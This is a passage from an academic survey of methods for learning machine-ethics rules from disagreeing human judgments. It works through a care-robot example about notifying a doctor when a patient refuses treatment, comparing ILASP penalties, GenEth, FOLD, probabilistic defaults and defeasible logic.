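A careful analyst could notice the problem, because three judges who erred independently 57% of the time would agree on all seven cases only about once in 11,000 tries. With four or more judges, the votes contain more information than the model needs, and Walter and Irwig point out that analysts can use the surplus to test the model's fit. Such tests need far more than ten cases. If nobody runs one, the bias is predictable. Torrance (1994) found that when some observers' errors depend on each other, the estimates overstate those observers' accuracy and understate the accuracy of independent observers.

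Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, measured the problem in simulations with 150 labellers, 80% from a majority group and 20% from a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied how often the groups' true opinions differed and how often people labelled at random. Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model and three related models recovered the majority's opinions well, but they recovered the minority's less accurately the more often the groups' true opinions differed.

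NUTMEG, their own model, allows each group its own true label for each item and still estimates how often each person departs from their group's label. It recovered most of both groups' opinions. Its estimates of people's reliability had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, the most similar older model. A model of this kind could count all seven judges as reliable if it were applied to the ten cases.

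NUTMEG had an advantage in these simulations because the simulated people behaved exactly as it assumes, with one opinion per group plus random lapses. On real data, language models trained on its labels predicted each group's ratings of politeness better than models trained on majority labels, but the differences for offensiveness were not significant. NUTMEG also needs many more labels per item to estimate the opinions of small minorities. Five were enough for 92% accuracy on a group's opinions when it made up 30% of the labellers, but 15 were not enough when it made up 10%.

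Fleisig and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the word "bias". If researchers define the truth as the average label, anyone far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but not necessarily prejudiced. She may know more than the others because the question concerns people like her, as it might for a judge who has refused treatment.

One method they recommend is to check labellers on items on which reasonable people would not disagree. The robot's data set already has ten such judgments from each group, and all of them are right. That gives no reason to trust group 1 less than group 2. But it is only weak evidence that group 1 is very reliable, because people who err 26% of the time would still get all ten right about once in 20 tries, and everyone may err more on harder cases.

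### Penalties from a classifier's confidence

Some systems set penalties without counting votes. Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2021), in *FFNSL*, use a neural network to turn images into facts for ILASP or FastLAS. In one task, the network identifies four playing cards and the learner has to work out the rule for winning the trick. The penalty depends on the network's least confident reading:

penalty = ⌊100 × lowest confidence⌋ + 1

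The brackets mean rounding down. If the network's confidence in the four cards is 0.95, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.94, the penalty is 81.

FFNSL's penalties are on a different scale from those of the error-rate formula. The formula gives a penalty of 2 to a verdict with an 80% chance of being right, and 0 to one with a 50% chance, because that verdict carries no information about a yes-or-no question. FFNSL gives them 81 and 51. With penalties this large, the length of a rule hardly matters, and even very doubtful examples still have considerable influence.

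Confidence is also useful only if it tracks accuracy. Cunnington and colleagues tested the system on unfamiliar card designs. On one deck, a standard network was at least 95% confident in 96% of its readings, although only 7% of them were correct. When nearly all the training images came from unfamiliar decks, penalties based on this network's confidence did no better than a constant penalty of 10. Penalties from a network designed to express uncertainty gave a clear benefit with the most misleading deck. If judges rate their own confidence, those ratings would likewise need to be checked against the judges' consistency.

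In the robot example, FFNSL's confidence would apply to the facts of each case, not to the judges' verdicts. Suppose a network processes a patient's speech and gives 80% confidence that her refusal is informed. Every judgment on that record then has a penalty of 81, whichever way it went. The split is still four to three, but the one-vote margin is now worth 81 points, so H2 wins easily, and the moral disagreement has been settled by the network's confidence in its reading of the patient.

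*Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* combines the network's confidence with the error rate of the current rules. This is sensible while the network is still learning to read digits. With moral verdicts, it could give extra weight to judgments that already fit the rules, making an early mistake harder to correct.

### Keeping the evidence beside the norm

In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017) give each learned norm an interval between 0 and 1 that summarizes the evidence for and against it, so this information remains available after learning. The lower end, called belief, is the weight of evidence for the norm, and the upper end, called plausibility, is 1 minus the weight of evidence against it. In their example, the permission to read in a library has an interval from 0.8 to 0.95, and the prohibition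 on talking there has one from 0.3 to 0.6. A wide interval means there is little evidence.

The algorithm takes one source at a time. It replaces the old belief with a weighted average of that belief and the one suggested by the new source, and it updates plausibility in the same way. The format allows a different reliability for each source, but in the paper's data, in which 360 people judged which actions certain places permit, all participants counted equally.

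A simplified version can be applied to the norm that the robot should notify a doctor about an informed refusal. The interval starts at 0 to 1, which represents complete ignorance, and each verdict has the same weight as that starting point. Three votes for and four against give an interval from 0.375 to 0.5, while 399 for and 400 against give one from 0.499 to 0.5. The designers could then tell a question that needs more judges from one on which many judges are evenly divided.

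If every new verdict gets a fixed weight of 0.2, the result depends on the order of the judges. Hearing group 1 first gives an interval from 0.20 to 0.41, and hearing group 2 first gives one from 0.49 to 0.70. Sarathy and colleagues mention that users can tune the updates to the order of the data. This is reasonable when norms change over time, but arbitrary when seven people fill in the same form in one afternoon.

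### A majority rule that nobody holds

Condensing votes can also create a rule that none of the voters accepts. Suppose the record has three facts: the harm is serious, the patient is confused, and she lives alone. Ana thinks the robot should notify a doctor exactly when the harm is serious. Ben cares only about whether the patient is confused, and Carla only about whether the patient lives alone. Each rule has length 2.

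The three judge all eight combinations of facts without a single mistake. The majority says "notify" whenever at least two of the facts hold, and the shortest set of rules that reproduces this has a length of 9:

`notify :- serious_harm, confused.`

`notify :- serious_harm, alone.`

`notify :- confused, alone.`

Whether ILASP learns this depends on the penalty. In the table, each example has the majority label and a penalty of p times the vote margin. The rule in the middle row applies if one judge's condition holds or if both of the other judges' conditions hold, for example "notify if the harm is serious, or if the patient is both confused and alone".

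| Hypothesis | Length | Score, p = 1 | Score, p = 3 | Score, p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge's rule | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| One judge's condition, or the other two together | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| At least two of three | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

At a low penalty, ILASP learns one judge's rule, chosen arbitrarily, and at a high penalty it learns the majority's rule. The majority's rule has some merit as a compromise, since it matches 18 of the 24 individual verdicts, while any one judge's rule matches 16. But it would be wrong to present it as what the judges believe. A designer who learned a separate rule for each judge would recover all three beliefs, and would then have to decide how to combine them.

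Voting on the rules directly does not help. All three judges agree that one of the three facts alone decides the matter, but each chooses a different fact, and only one chooses serious harm. A majority therefore rejects each of the three rules, even though all the judges agree that one of them is right.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that such conflicts are not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge logically connected statements, such as two separate claims and the claim that both are true. It shows that no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments, including everything that follows from them, while meeting three conditions:

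- It accepts any combination of individual views, as long as each person's views are complete and consistent.
- It treats all the people alike.
- It settles each statement using only the votes on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

The theorem proves that any procedure must violate at least one of the conditions. It does not prove that groups can never reach consistent judgments, or that conflicts are common. ILASP violates the last condition, because its verdict on informed refusals depends partly on the length of the rule that the other cases require. It can therefore choose H1 even though most judges of informed refusals oppose it. In return, the output is always a single program whose verdicts follow from its rules.

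The theorem also applies if the designers decide the recorded facts by vote. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla now all accept H2 but disagree about one patient. Ana thinks the harm is serious and the refusal uninformed, so she says "notify". Ben thinks the harm is serious but the refusal informed, and Carla thinks the refusal is uninformed but the harm slight, so both say "do not notify". By majority vote, the harm is serious, the refusal is uninformed, and the robot should not notify. The resulting example contradicts H2, which all three judges accept. If the designers instead record each judge's verdict with that judge's own view of the facts, they get three examples, and H2 covers them all.

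## Learning only from agreed cases and looking for missing features

The robot's designers could also withhold the seven disputed verdicts from the learner. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have long defended this policy. They train only on cases where ethicists agree about the right action, and they hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a system that follows this policy. When verdicts contradict each other, the system also has a procedure to look for a feature missing from the description of the cases.

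### How GenEth learns a principle

GenEth takes an ethicist through a series of cases and learns a principle from the answers. In the main example, a car's automatic system must decide whether to take control from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. As in MedEthEx, the ethicist rates each action on the relevant duties, and GenEth represents the case as the preferred action's ratings minus the other action's.

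In Case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. The duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy. In that order, taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers to leave the driver in control, so the positive case is the second set of scores minus the first, (0, 0, 2). GenEth adds the reverse, (0, 0, −2), as a negative case.

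A principle has one or more clauses, and each clause sets a lower bound for every duty:

p(a₁, a₂) ← (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) ∨ … ∨ (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

Here Δd is the amount by which action a₁ does better than a₂ on duty d. Action a₁ counts as preferable if the differences meet every bound in at least one clause. GenEth finds the bounds as follows:

1. Set every bound to its lowest possible value, so that the clause covers all the cases, positive and negative.
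2. Raise the bounds until the clause covers no negative case.
3. If this leaves a positive case uncovered, add another clause at the lowest values and raise its bounds in the same way.
4. Stop when the clauses together cover every positive case and no negative one.

For Case 1, the process starts at (−2, −2, −2). Raising the bound on autonomy to −1 is enough to exclude (0, 0, −2), so the first principle is (−2, −2, −1). In Case 2, the driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist prefers taking control, which gives (0, 2, −2). Any single clause low enough to cover both positive cases would also cover (0, 0, −2), so GenEth learns two clauses, (−2, −1, −1) and (−2, 1, −2). The second clause makes an action preferable whenever it is at least one point better at staying in lane.

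A later case, in which a driver speeds to a hospital, adds two more duties, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm. Another, in which a driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind, leads the ethicist to widen the scale for collisions and harm from ±1 to ±2.

### When two ethicists contradict each other

Suppose a second ethicist considers Case 1 and prefers to take control. Her positive case is (0, 0, −2) and her negative case is (0, 0, 2). Each triple is now both a positive and a negative case, so no bounds can separate the two verdicts, as with a dispute over MedEthEx's antibiotic case.

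Anderson and Anderson reason that if two cases are ethically identical, an action cannot be right in one and wrong in the other. If both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in some way that the ratings do not show. Either one case has a relevant feature that the other lacks, or both have the same feature to different degrees and the rating scale is too coarse to show this. GenEth can detect the contradiction automatically, but the ethicists have to find the difference.

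Perhaps the second ethicist pictured a driver who had nodded off and swerved by luck, so that taking control would prevent imminent harm. If the duty to prevent imminent harm is added as a fourth entry, rated 1 for taking control and −1 for leaving the driver in control, her case becomes (0, 0, −2, 2) and the first ethicist's becomes (0, 0, 2, 0). Two clauses now fit both cases. One requires an advantage of at least 1 in preventing harm, and the other requires that the action be no more than 1 worse on either autonomy or harm.

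A finer scale can also work, but only on the right duty. If the ethicists agreed only that taking control from a drowsy driver violates autonomy less, the second ethicist's case might become (0, 0, −1), with (0, 0, 1) as its negative. GenEth sets only lower bounds, so any bounds that admit −1 also admit 1, and she would contradict herself even if nobody else had judged the case. For the same reason, GenEth cannot learn a preference for an action that is worse on one duty and better on none. She has to name some respect in which taking control is better, which seems a fair thing to ask of her.

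### A candidate feature for the informed refusals

The robot's designers could put the same question to their seven judges. Suppose the three in group 1 say that they pictured a patient with young children at home, and the four in group 2 say that they pictured one without. The designers add `young_children.` to group 1's three records and run ILASP again. The best hypothesis is now:

`notify :- serious_harm, not informed_refusal.`

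`notify :- young_children.`

It has a length of 5 and covers all 27 judgments, so it scores 5 at any penalty and beats both H1 and H2. This resolves the conflict without discarding either group's judgments.

However, the second rule is too broad. Under it, the doctor is notified even when a parent skips a harmless vitamin pill, because none of the ten cases without serious harm mentions children. At penalty 2, one "do not notify" verdict on such a case would make ILASP add `serious_harm` to the rule. The designers also need to revisit the 20 older records, because nobody asked about children when writing them and the program treats the missing information as "no". The new fact also triples the number of permitted rules from 9 to 27, which raises the number of candidate hypotheses from 512 to about 134 million.

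### Does a contradiction mean that a feature is missing?

Anderson and Anderson's reasoning is sound if both verdicts are correct, but that is in doubt when two judges disagree. One judge may have made a mistake, in which case there is no difference between the cases to find. The judges may also weigh the same features differently, a possibility that Anderson and Anderson list themselves. If group 1 simply gives more weight to preventing harm, no fact about the patient will reconcile its verdict with group 2's.

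A designer who keeps looking will probably find a feature that separates the groups by chance. Suppose the seven disputed judgments concern seven patients, three in group 1 and four in group 2, whose files contain other yes-or-no facts that have nothing to do with the verdicts. If each fact is as likely to be true as false for each patient, it has a 1 in 64 chance of separating the groups. With 20 such facts, the chance that at least one separates the groups is 27%. With 50, it is 55%.

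ILASP's preference for short hypotheses gives little protection here. The extra rule adds 2 to the length but removes three penalties, so it improves the score even when each penalty is only 1. A single mistake is less dangerous, because at penalty 1 ILASP would leave it uncovered rather than add a rule. GenEth cannot leave a verdict uncovered, so anyone who trusts a mistaken verdict has to find a feature or a finer degree to explain it.

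To check whether a feature was invented, the designers could ask all seven judges for new judgments on both versions of the case, one with young children and one without. If the children explain the split, everyone should say "notify" in the first version and "do not notify" in the second. If group 1 says "notify" both times, the children were not the reason. GenEth's procedure does not include this test, and the contradiction disappears as soon as the ratings differ.

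There is also no agreed standard for rejecting a bad feature. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, survey systems of this kind and find little understanding of what makes a suitable ethical feature. They note that a later robot based on GenEth uses "readiness", which mostly concerns its battery, alongside the abstract feature "good".

### The Ethical Turing Test

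Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles in four domains: medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists, including the project's own, answered 28 multiple-choice questions about which action was preferable. The researchers then compared these answers with the system's, a method they call the Ethical Turing Test. About 60% of the questions repeated cases from the training data.

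The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. The project's ethicist agreed every time, so the other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. This is reasonable evidence that the principles reflect more than one person's opinions, although reusing training cases made the test easier.

All five ethicists agreed with the system on 17 questions, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11. Anderson and Anderson conclude that there was a consensus on all 28, but the majority was narrow on some of them. The 11 disputed questions had 17 dissenting answers between them, with no more than two on any one question, so six had two dissenters and five had one. The project's own ethicist never dissented, so on those six questions the four outside ethicists split two against two and the project's ethicist supplied the majority.

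When ethicists are evenly split on a question, either answer matches half of them, so the match rate cannot show which answer is right. A high overall rate can also hide a disagreement between two rules. H1 and H2 would both score close to GenEth's 88% on the robot's 27 judgments, yet they give opposite answers to the only disputed question.

Anderson and Anderson expect that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would increase agreement among the ethicists. It might do so by removing misunderstandings, but it would also steer the ethicists towards the features the system already uses. An ethicist who had noticed a missing feature would then have less chance to show it.

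### Do ethicists agree where machines act?

The policy needs enough agreed cases to train on. Anderson and Anderson argue that consensus is likely to emerge in many areas where people will use autonomous machines, partly because we agree more readily about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat each other. The philosopher Colin Allen, interviewed in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), also sees a surprising amount of agreement in practical ethics. In his view, philosophers are drawn to hard cases because these test their theories. Utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists can all agree that it is wrong to stab the stranger in the next seat on the train.

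Dennis and Fisher hold that there is no consensus on the nature of morality or on the key moral values. People with different theories can still give the same verdict, so this does not refute Allen. A bigger problem for the policy is that people tend to disagree in the very cases where a designer needs guidance. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes the guidelines that a German committee drafted for automated vehicles. The committee firmly banned distinctions based on age or gender, but its statements on contested trade-offs, such as how to divide risk between passengers and pedestrians, were inconclusive.

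Anderson and Anderson found the least agreement about refusals of treatment. They reply that this domain is so sensitive that people are less likely to use an autonomous system there. But their *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* had already applied the principle about refused treatment to EthEl, a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. In EthEl, notifying a supervisor replaces trying to change the patient's mind. So even an ordinary medication reminder raises the sensitive question when the patient refuses.

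Their own examples point in opposite directions. Under the principle that MedEthEx learned, a fully autonomous refusal stands, as group 2 thinks it should. Awad and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot caregiver that must notify a doctor if accepting the refusal would cause any harm, with no exception for autonomous patients, as group 1 would want. The second principle is only an illustration, but it shows how easily the informed refusal can be decided either way.

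The number of cases left out depends on what counts as a consensus. If the Andersons required unanimity, they would have to drop 11 of their 28 test questions. If a bare majority is enough, a four-to-three vote is also a consensus, and the robot's designers have no cases to leave out.

### Is the agreed answer the right one?

Ethicists could also agree and be wrong. Michael and Susan Anderson reply that ethics has experts like any other discipline, and that people who have spent their careers on it have greater insight. They also adopt a method from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people generalise from intuitions about particular cases and test the result on further cases. This can expose a mistaken verdict, unless the ethicists make the same mistake about the further cases.

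Hooker and Kim object that irrelevant details of a situation can sway moral intuitions, and that professionals' intuitions do not differ significantly from other people's. Their evidence for the second claim is weak because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not directly study their intuitions.

A better reason for caution is that people can agree and still be wrong. Anderson and Anderson answer relativists by pointing out that people now generally accept that slavery is wrong, although they once did not. The example shows that agreement can emerge on a disputed question, but also that an earlier generation could have trained a machine on settled opinion and got a terrible rule. Agreement among today's ethicists is some evidence that a verdict is right, especially if they reached it independently, but it is weaker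 evidence if they all learned from the same few textbooks.

### What the learner does without the hard cases

Suppose the designers accept the policy and delete the seven disputed judgments. ILASP then learns H1, the plain rule about serious harm, from the other 20. Nothing in those 20 mentions informed refusals, so H1 applies to them too, and the robot will call a doctor about every one. This contradicts four of the seven deleted judgments. The designers meant to leave the question open, but the robot will follow group 1's view because of ILASP's preference for short rules.

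GenEth also generalises beyond its training cases. The principle it learns from Case 1 alone would leave a driver in control even if that meant a collision, because autonomy is the only duty with a bound above the minimum. The later case with the bale of hay corrects this. Difficult cases show where one duty gives way to another, and a learner trained without them has to generalise without that evidence.

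The accuracy figures will not show the gap. The robot looks more reliable only because the designers removed the cases on which it could fail, leaving only judgments that H1 covers.

Anderson and Anderson's full position avoids this problem, since it also forbids the machine to act in contested cases. To obey, though, the robot has to recognise them. The designers must keep the disputed judgments at least long enough to write a rule such as:

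`defer :- serious_harm, informed_refusal.`

They would also have to make this rule override `notify`, or the robot would reach both conclusions. Even then, it would catch only conflicts that somebody had already recorded.

### When the robot declines to decide

An engineer would normally have a machine do nothing or ask a person when the right action is unclear. But doing nothing about an informed refusal is what group 2 recommends, and asking a doctor is effectively what group 1 recommends. The groups disagree about whether the robot should tell the doctor, and asking the doctor does that. Hooker and Kim's point that declining to choose is itself a choice therefore applies especially strongly here.

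The designers could leave the robot out of this work altogether and have nurses bring the medicine. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson would limit machines to activities where a moral consensus exists, even if people then cannot use them as they would like. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) restricts the ban to matters on which there is no consensus "at present", which allows for later agreement. A nurse will face the same dilemma as the robot, but she can talk to the patient and answer for what she decides, which is a good argument for leaving the decision to a person. Still, the policy is not neutral, because a patient may go without her medicine if no nurse is free.

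In an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson says that until recently she and Michael Anderson would have kept machines out of life-and-death decisions, which are controversial even among ethicists. She now thinks that driverless cars would cause fewer deaths than human drivers, so keeping them off the road would itself cause harm. If the public will accept the cars only after having a say in how they behave, she would let people vote on the difficult scenarios and adopt the majority's view. She considers this consistent with her old position because humans would still make the decisions and the cars would only carry them out. In the same interview, Michael Anderson suggests that when a machine's conflicting duties are closely matched and time runs out, it could simply pick either action.

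Awad and colleagues, including both Andersons, base a method on the idea of a public vote. They give members of the public short scenarios in which values conflict, then use inductive logic programming to extract a policy from the answers. In a passage from their discussion, quoted in Ethical Psychology's *Artificial Intelligence*, they recommend consulting experts first and using citizens' preferences to decide if the experts cannot agree. They acknowledge that the public may be biased or poorly informed, and that a majority may impose its interests on a minority.

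A public vote gives the designers an answer for informed refusals, but they must again decide how to combine the votes. Because the learner that Awad and colleagues describe must still cover every positive example and no negative one, the designers would have to reduce each split vote to a single verdict before training. The learned policy would then contain no record of the losing votes.

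## Treating contrary judgments as exceptions to a rule

The robot's designers could instead keep all 27 judgments and treat some of the contrary ones as exceptions. This requires a defeasible rule, which holds by default but not when a stated exception applies. For example, H2 has the robot notify a doctor about serious harm unless there is an informed refusal.

Default logic, a formal system for this kind of reasoning, writes a default as

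A : M B / Γ

*FOLD-R++* (2021) explains that this means the conclusion Γ follows if A holds and it is consistent to believe B. For the robot, A is serious harm, B is the absence of an informed refusal, and Γ is notifying the doctor. A logic program expresses the same default as an ordinary rule with "not". In that paper's terms, `serious_harm` is the default part of H2 and `not informed_refusal` is the exception part.

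### Telling an exception from an error

A single contrary verdict could be an exception or an error, and it takes several cases to tell which. An exception should recur whenever its defeating feature is present, but there is no particular reason to expect errors to follow that feature.

All four verdicts that contradict H1 concern informed refusals. If they had been spread at random among the 17 judgments H1 applies to, all four would have concerned informed refusals only about 1.5% of the time, so random slips are a poor explanation.

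The same test also works if H2 is taken as the rule. The three "notify" verdicts are then the contrary ones, and they too all concern informed refusals (about a 5% chance). So recurrence is evidence that the feature affects people's verdicts, but it does not show that the feature defeats the rule.

Errors can recur as well. If the form printed the word "informed" in small grey type, readers would make the same mistake in case after case with that feature. The designers could reprint the form in clearer type and ask again. The contrary judgments should persist if they reflect a real exception rather than a misreading.

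### Duties that give way

The philosopher W. D. Ross described moral rules of this kind in *The Right and the Good* (1930). In his view we have several basic prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and helping people, and each settles what to do unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise if she can help the victims of an accident. The promise still carries some weight, and she ought to make it up to her friend. Ross gave no general ranking of the duties and thought that people must judge each conflict individually. The Andersons build on this idea by scoring options on separate duties, but they use a learner to look for a general principle, which Ross did not provide.

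John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) formalizes this idea. A reason is a fact that triggers a default rule, and a priority ordering decides between triggered defaults that conflict. A default can also be excluded from consideration. An informed refusal might outweigh the harm, or it might exclude the harm from the doctor's consideration. H2 gives the same verdict on both readings, but the readings can lead to different verdicts when there is another reason to notify, such as young children at home, because outweighed harm can still add to that reason and excluded harm cannot.

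H2 also keeps no trace of the duty that gave way. If the designers agree with Ross that an outweighed duty still matters, they might want the robot to check on the patient later, and they would have to write a separate rule for that:

`follow_up :- serious_harm, informed_refusal.`

### Listing exceptions, then looking for a pattern

Around 1990, Michael Bain and Stephen Muggleton developed a method called closed-world specialisation, which repairs a rule that covers too much. Suppose each of the robot's judgments has a name, from j1 to j27, and the learner has arrived at H1. It adds a condition that the case is not abnormal:

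`notify(X) :- serious_harm(X), not ab(X).`

The learner records the four contrary cases as abnormal by name, then tries to replace the list with a rule such as `ab(X) :- informed_refusal(X).` Here X stands for any case. A contrary case that fits no such rule stays on the list. It doesn't affect new patients, because no new patient has its name, but the list doesn't distinguish a slip from a genuine one-off exception.

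In 1992, Ashwin Srinivasan, Muggleton and Bain proposed using compression to separate exceptions from noise. *Compression, Significance, and Accuracy* (Muggleton, Srinivasan and Bain, 1992) describes a compression measure. An imaginary machine reads an input tape containing the hypothesis and the proofs of the examples, and writes the examples on an output tape. The hypothesis compresses the data if the input is shorter than the output. A noisy example also needs a correction code to switch its label, which lengthens the input.

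A rough count for the robot shows how the test works. Suppose somebody already knows H1 and how many of its 17 verdicts are wrong, and only needs to learn which ones. There are 2,380 ways to choose four verdicts out of 17, so listing the errors takes 11.2 bits. Adding the exception for informed refusals takes 2 bits (one condition out of four) and leaves three errors, which take another 9.4. The total of 11.4 bits is slightly more than the list alone, so the four verdicts would count as noise. With a vote of five to two, the list would take 12.6 bits and the exception with its remaining errors only 9.1, so the five verdicts would count as an exception.

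Muggleton and colleagues report that their method reliably identified artificial noise as incompressible. That is encouraging, but people's errors may have a pattern, which randomly added noise does not. If all seven judges had misread the same word on the form, a single short condition would describe their errors, and the compression test would accept them as an exception.

*A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta, 2017) describes a method by Dimopoulos and Kakas (1995) that learns exceptions from patterns in the negative examples. The method learns a default, then applies the same procedure recursively to the cases that contradict it and to any exceptions to those exceptions. The resulting program can contain rules with opposite conclusions, ranked by priority, and does not use negation as failure. A method like this cannot generalise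 from a contrary example that fits no pattern, so it needs some other way to handle one.

### What FOLD would learn from the robot's judges

Shakerin and colleagues' own learner, FOLD, uses negation as failure and deals with patternless examples explicitly. It starts with a rule that has no conditions and adds the one with the highest information gain:

gain = t × (log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀)))

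Here p₀ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples that the rule covers before the change, p₁ and n₁ are the numbers it covers afterwards, and t is the number of positives it covers both before and after. At this stage FOLD considers only conditions without "not". This prevents rules such as "whatever is not a cat or a penguin can fly", which an older learner, FOIL, produces from a small data set about animals.

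When no condition brings a gain, FOLD swaps the positive and negative examples and calls itself to learn the exception. If it finds no pattern there either, it lists the remaining positive examples by name and treats them as noise. Shakerin and colleagues prove that the result covers every positive example and no negative one.

Running FOLD on the robot's data gives a surprising result, assuming that FOLD retains all the "notify" judgments while it searches for exceptions, as the proof of full coverage requires.

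1. The rule without conditions covers 13 "notify" and 14 "do not notify" verdicts. Adding `serious_harm` leaves 13 and 4, a gain of 8.7, while adding `informed_refusal` brings a loss. FOLD adds `serious_harm`.
2. No further condition helps, so FOLD swaps the labels and looks for a rule that describes the four "do not notify" verdicts.
3. The condition `informed_refusal` picks out all four, along with the three "notify" verdicts, for a gain of 5.1.
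4. FOLD swaps the labels again to find an exception that covers those three. The seven records are identical, so there is none, and FOLD lists the four "do not notify" cases by name.

The program it returns is equivalent to this one:

`notify(X) :- serious_harm(X), not ab0(X).`

`ab0(X) :- member(X, [j24, j25, j26, j27]).`

The resulting program fits all 27 judgments. But a new patient is not on the list, so the robot will override every future informed refusal. FOLD has classed the majority's verdicts as noise. A six-to-one vote for respecting refusals would have the same result, because a single "notify" verdict stops FOLD from stating the exception as a rule. FOLD also requires the positive and negative examples to be disjoint sets, so the seven judgments must concern seven different patients, and two judges cannot disagree about the same patient.

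A later paper, *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (2019), describes a version that also uses description length as a rough guide to limit hypothesis size and identify noise. This could make it less sensitive to one stray verdict, though the hypothesis still includes noisy examples by name.

Shakerin and colleagues illustrate noise with a jet. The examples show that it flies, but the data contain no other information about it, so FOLD lists it by name as noise. The label is correct, but the data don't record that a jet is a plane. In another of their examples, the data record which things are planes and which planes are damaged, and FOLD learns that planes fly unless damaged. So when FOLD finds no pattern, the label may be wrong or a feature may be missing. For a moral verdict, the designers have to ask the judge which it is.

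On ten standard data sets, a version of FOLD that handles numbers was more accurate than an older learner, ALEPH, on six, less accurate on one and equally accurate on three. The largest gap was on a credit data set of 125 cases (81% against 53%), where four of FOLD's rules had exceptions. On two data sets where FOLD learned no exceptions, the two systems' accuracies were within about one percentage point of each other. This suggests that learning exceptions improves accuracy when the data contain them. The comparison may overstate FOLD's advantage, because Shakerin and colleagues included data sets on which ALEPH does badly. They also did not test how well FOLD separates wrong labels from exceptions.

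### Defaults from probabilistic rules

In *Abnormal Predicates*, Khan and Belle (2025) start from rules that hold with some probability, such as "birds fly" at 0.96. They set an existing learner, ProbFOIL, to return every excluded category, which gives the rule that birds fly if they are not penguins, ostriches or dodos. Their program then groups the excluded categories under a new word, `ab_bird`, adds it to the data and runs ProbFOIL again. The second run returns the rule that birds fly unless they are abnormal, with no probability attached.

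If the first run on the robot's data returned H2, the program would mark all seven informed refusals as abnormal, including the three that group 1 judged "notify", because it looks up every case in an excluded category. The final default would look certain, although three of the seven relevant verdicts contradict it.

ProbFOIL could preserve the split because it accepts examples with probabilities. The designers could give `notify` a probability of 3/7 for each informed refusal. Each of these examples then counts as 3/7 positive and 4/7 negative, so H1 has an accuracy of 23/27 (85%) and H2 has 24/27 (89%). If they add to H2 a rule that concludes `notify` with probability 3/7 for informed refusals, accuracy rises to 100%. However, the new rule only restates the vote and doesn't determine what the robot should do for the next patient.

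Khan and Belle assume that the data are complete and correct, and their method has no way to handle a contrary example that fits no category. They also leave open what to do when the same exceptions fit two defaults. If every bird in the data is alive, penguins are equally good exceptions to "birds fly" and to "living things fly". If every patient at risk of serious harm were also over 80, the data could not show whether an informed refusal limits a duty about harm or a duty about old people. Khan and Belle suggest either skipping such a rule or creating both kinds of abnormality, and concede that they see no right answer. They measured only learning speed, on up to 1,000 generated data points, so their results provide no evidence about noise.

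### Rules with a separate ranking

H2 combines two ideas, that an informed refusal counts against notifying and that it counts for more than serious harm. Some formalisms keep these apart. Benjamin Johnston and Guido Governatori proposed in 2003 to learn legal theories in one of them, defeasible logic, from past cases. Its rules can reach opposite conclusions:

r₁: serious_harm ⇒ notify

r₂: informed_refusal ⇒ not notify

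A separate superiority relation determines which rule prevails. Both groups could accept the two rules, but group 1 would rank r₁ above r₂ and group 2 would do the reverse. If the theory doesn't rank one above the other, defeasible logic yields no conclusion about an informed refusal.

Assumption-based argumentation treats the same conflict as two arguments that attack each other. Each argument rests on facts, rules and at least one assumption, and one argument attacks another by concluding the contrary of one of its assumptions. For the robot, the argument for notifying could rest on the assumption that the usual duty applies, and the argument for holding back on the assumption that the patient decides. A stable extension is a set of assumptions that does not attack itself and attacks every assumption outside it. For serious harm alone, there is one stable extension, and in it the robot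 notifies a doctor. For an informed refusal, there are two, one for each verdict, unless a ranking removes one of the attacks.

People have usually written such frameworks by hand, for example to model medical guidelines. *Learning Brave Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks via ASP* (2024) automates this with a learner that extends a small framework by transformation rules until the framework can accept an argument for every positive example and none for any negative one. "Brave" means that acceptance in one stable extension is enough. If the designers entered "notify" for three patients and "hold back" for the other four, all as positive examples, the framework with two mutually attacking arguments could accept all seven. This makes the disagreement explicit but leaves the robot without a verdict.

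ASP can also express a ranking, through what Law and colleagues call weak constraints. These do not rule out any answer set. They add a cost to the ones that violate them, and the solver minimises costs at the highest priority level first. Group 1's view could look like this:

`0 { notify } 1 :- serious_harm.`

`:~ serious_harm, not notify. [1@2]`

`:~ informed_refusal, notify. [1@1]`

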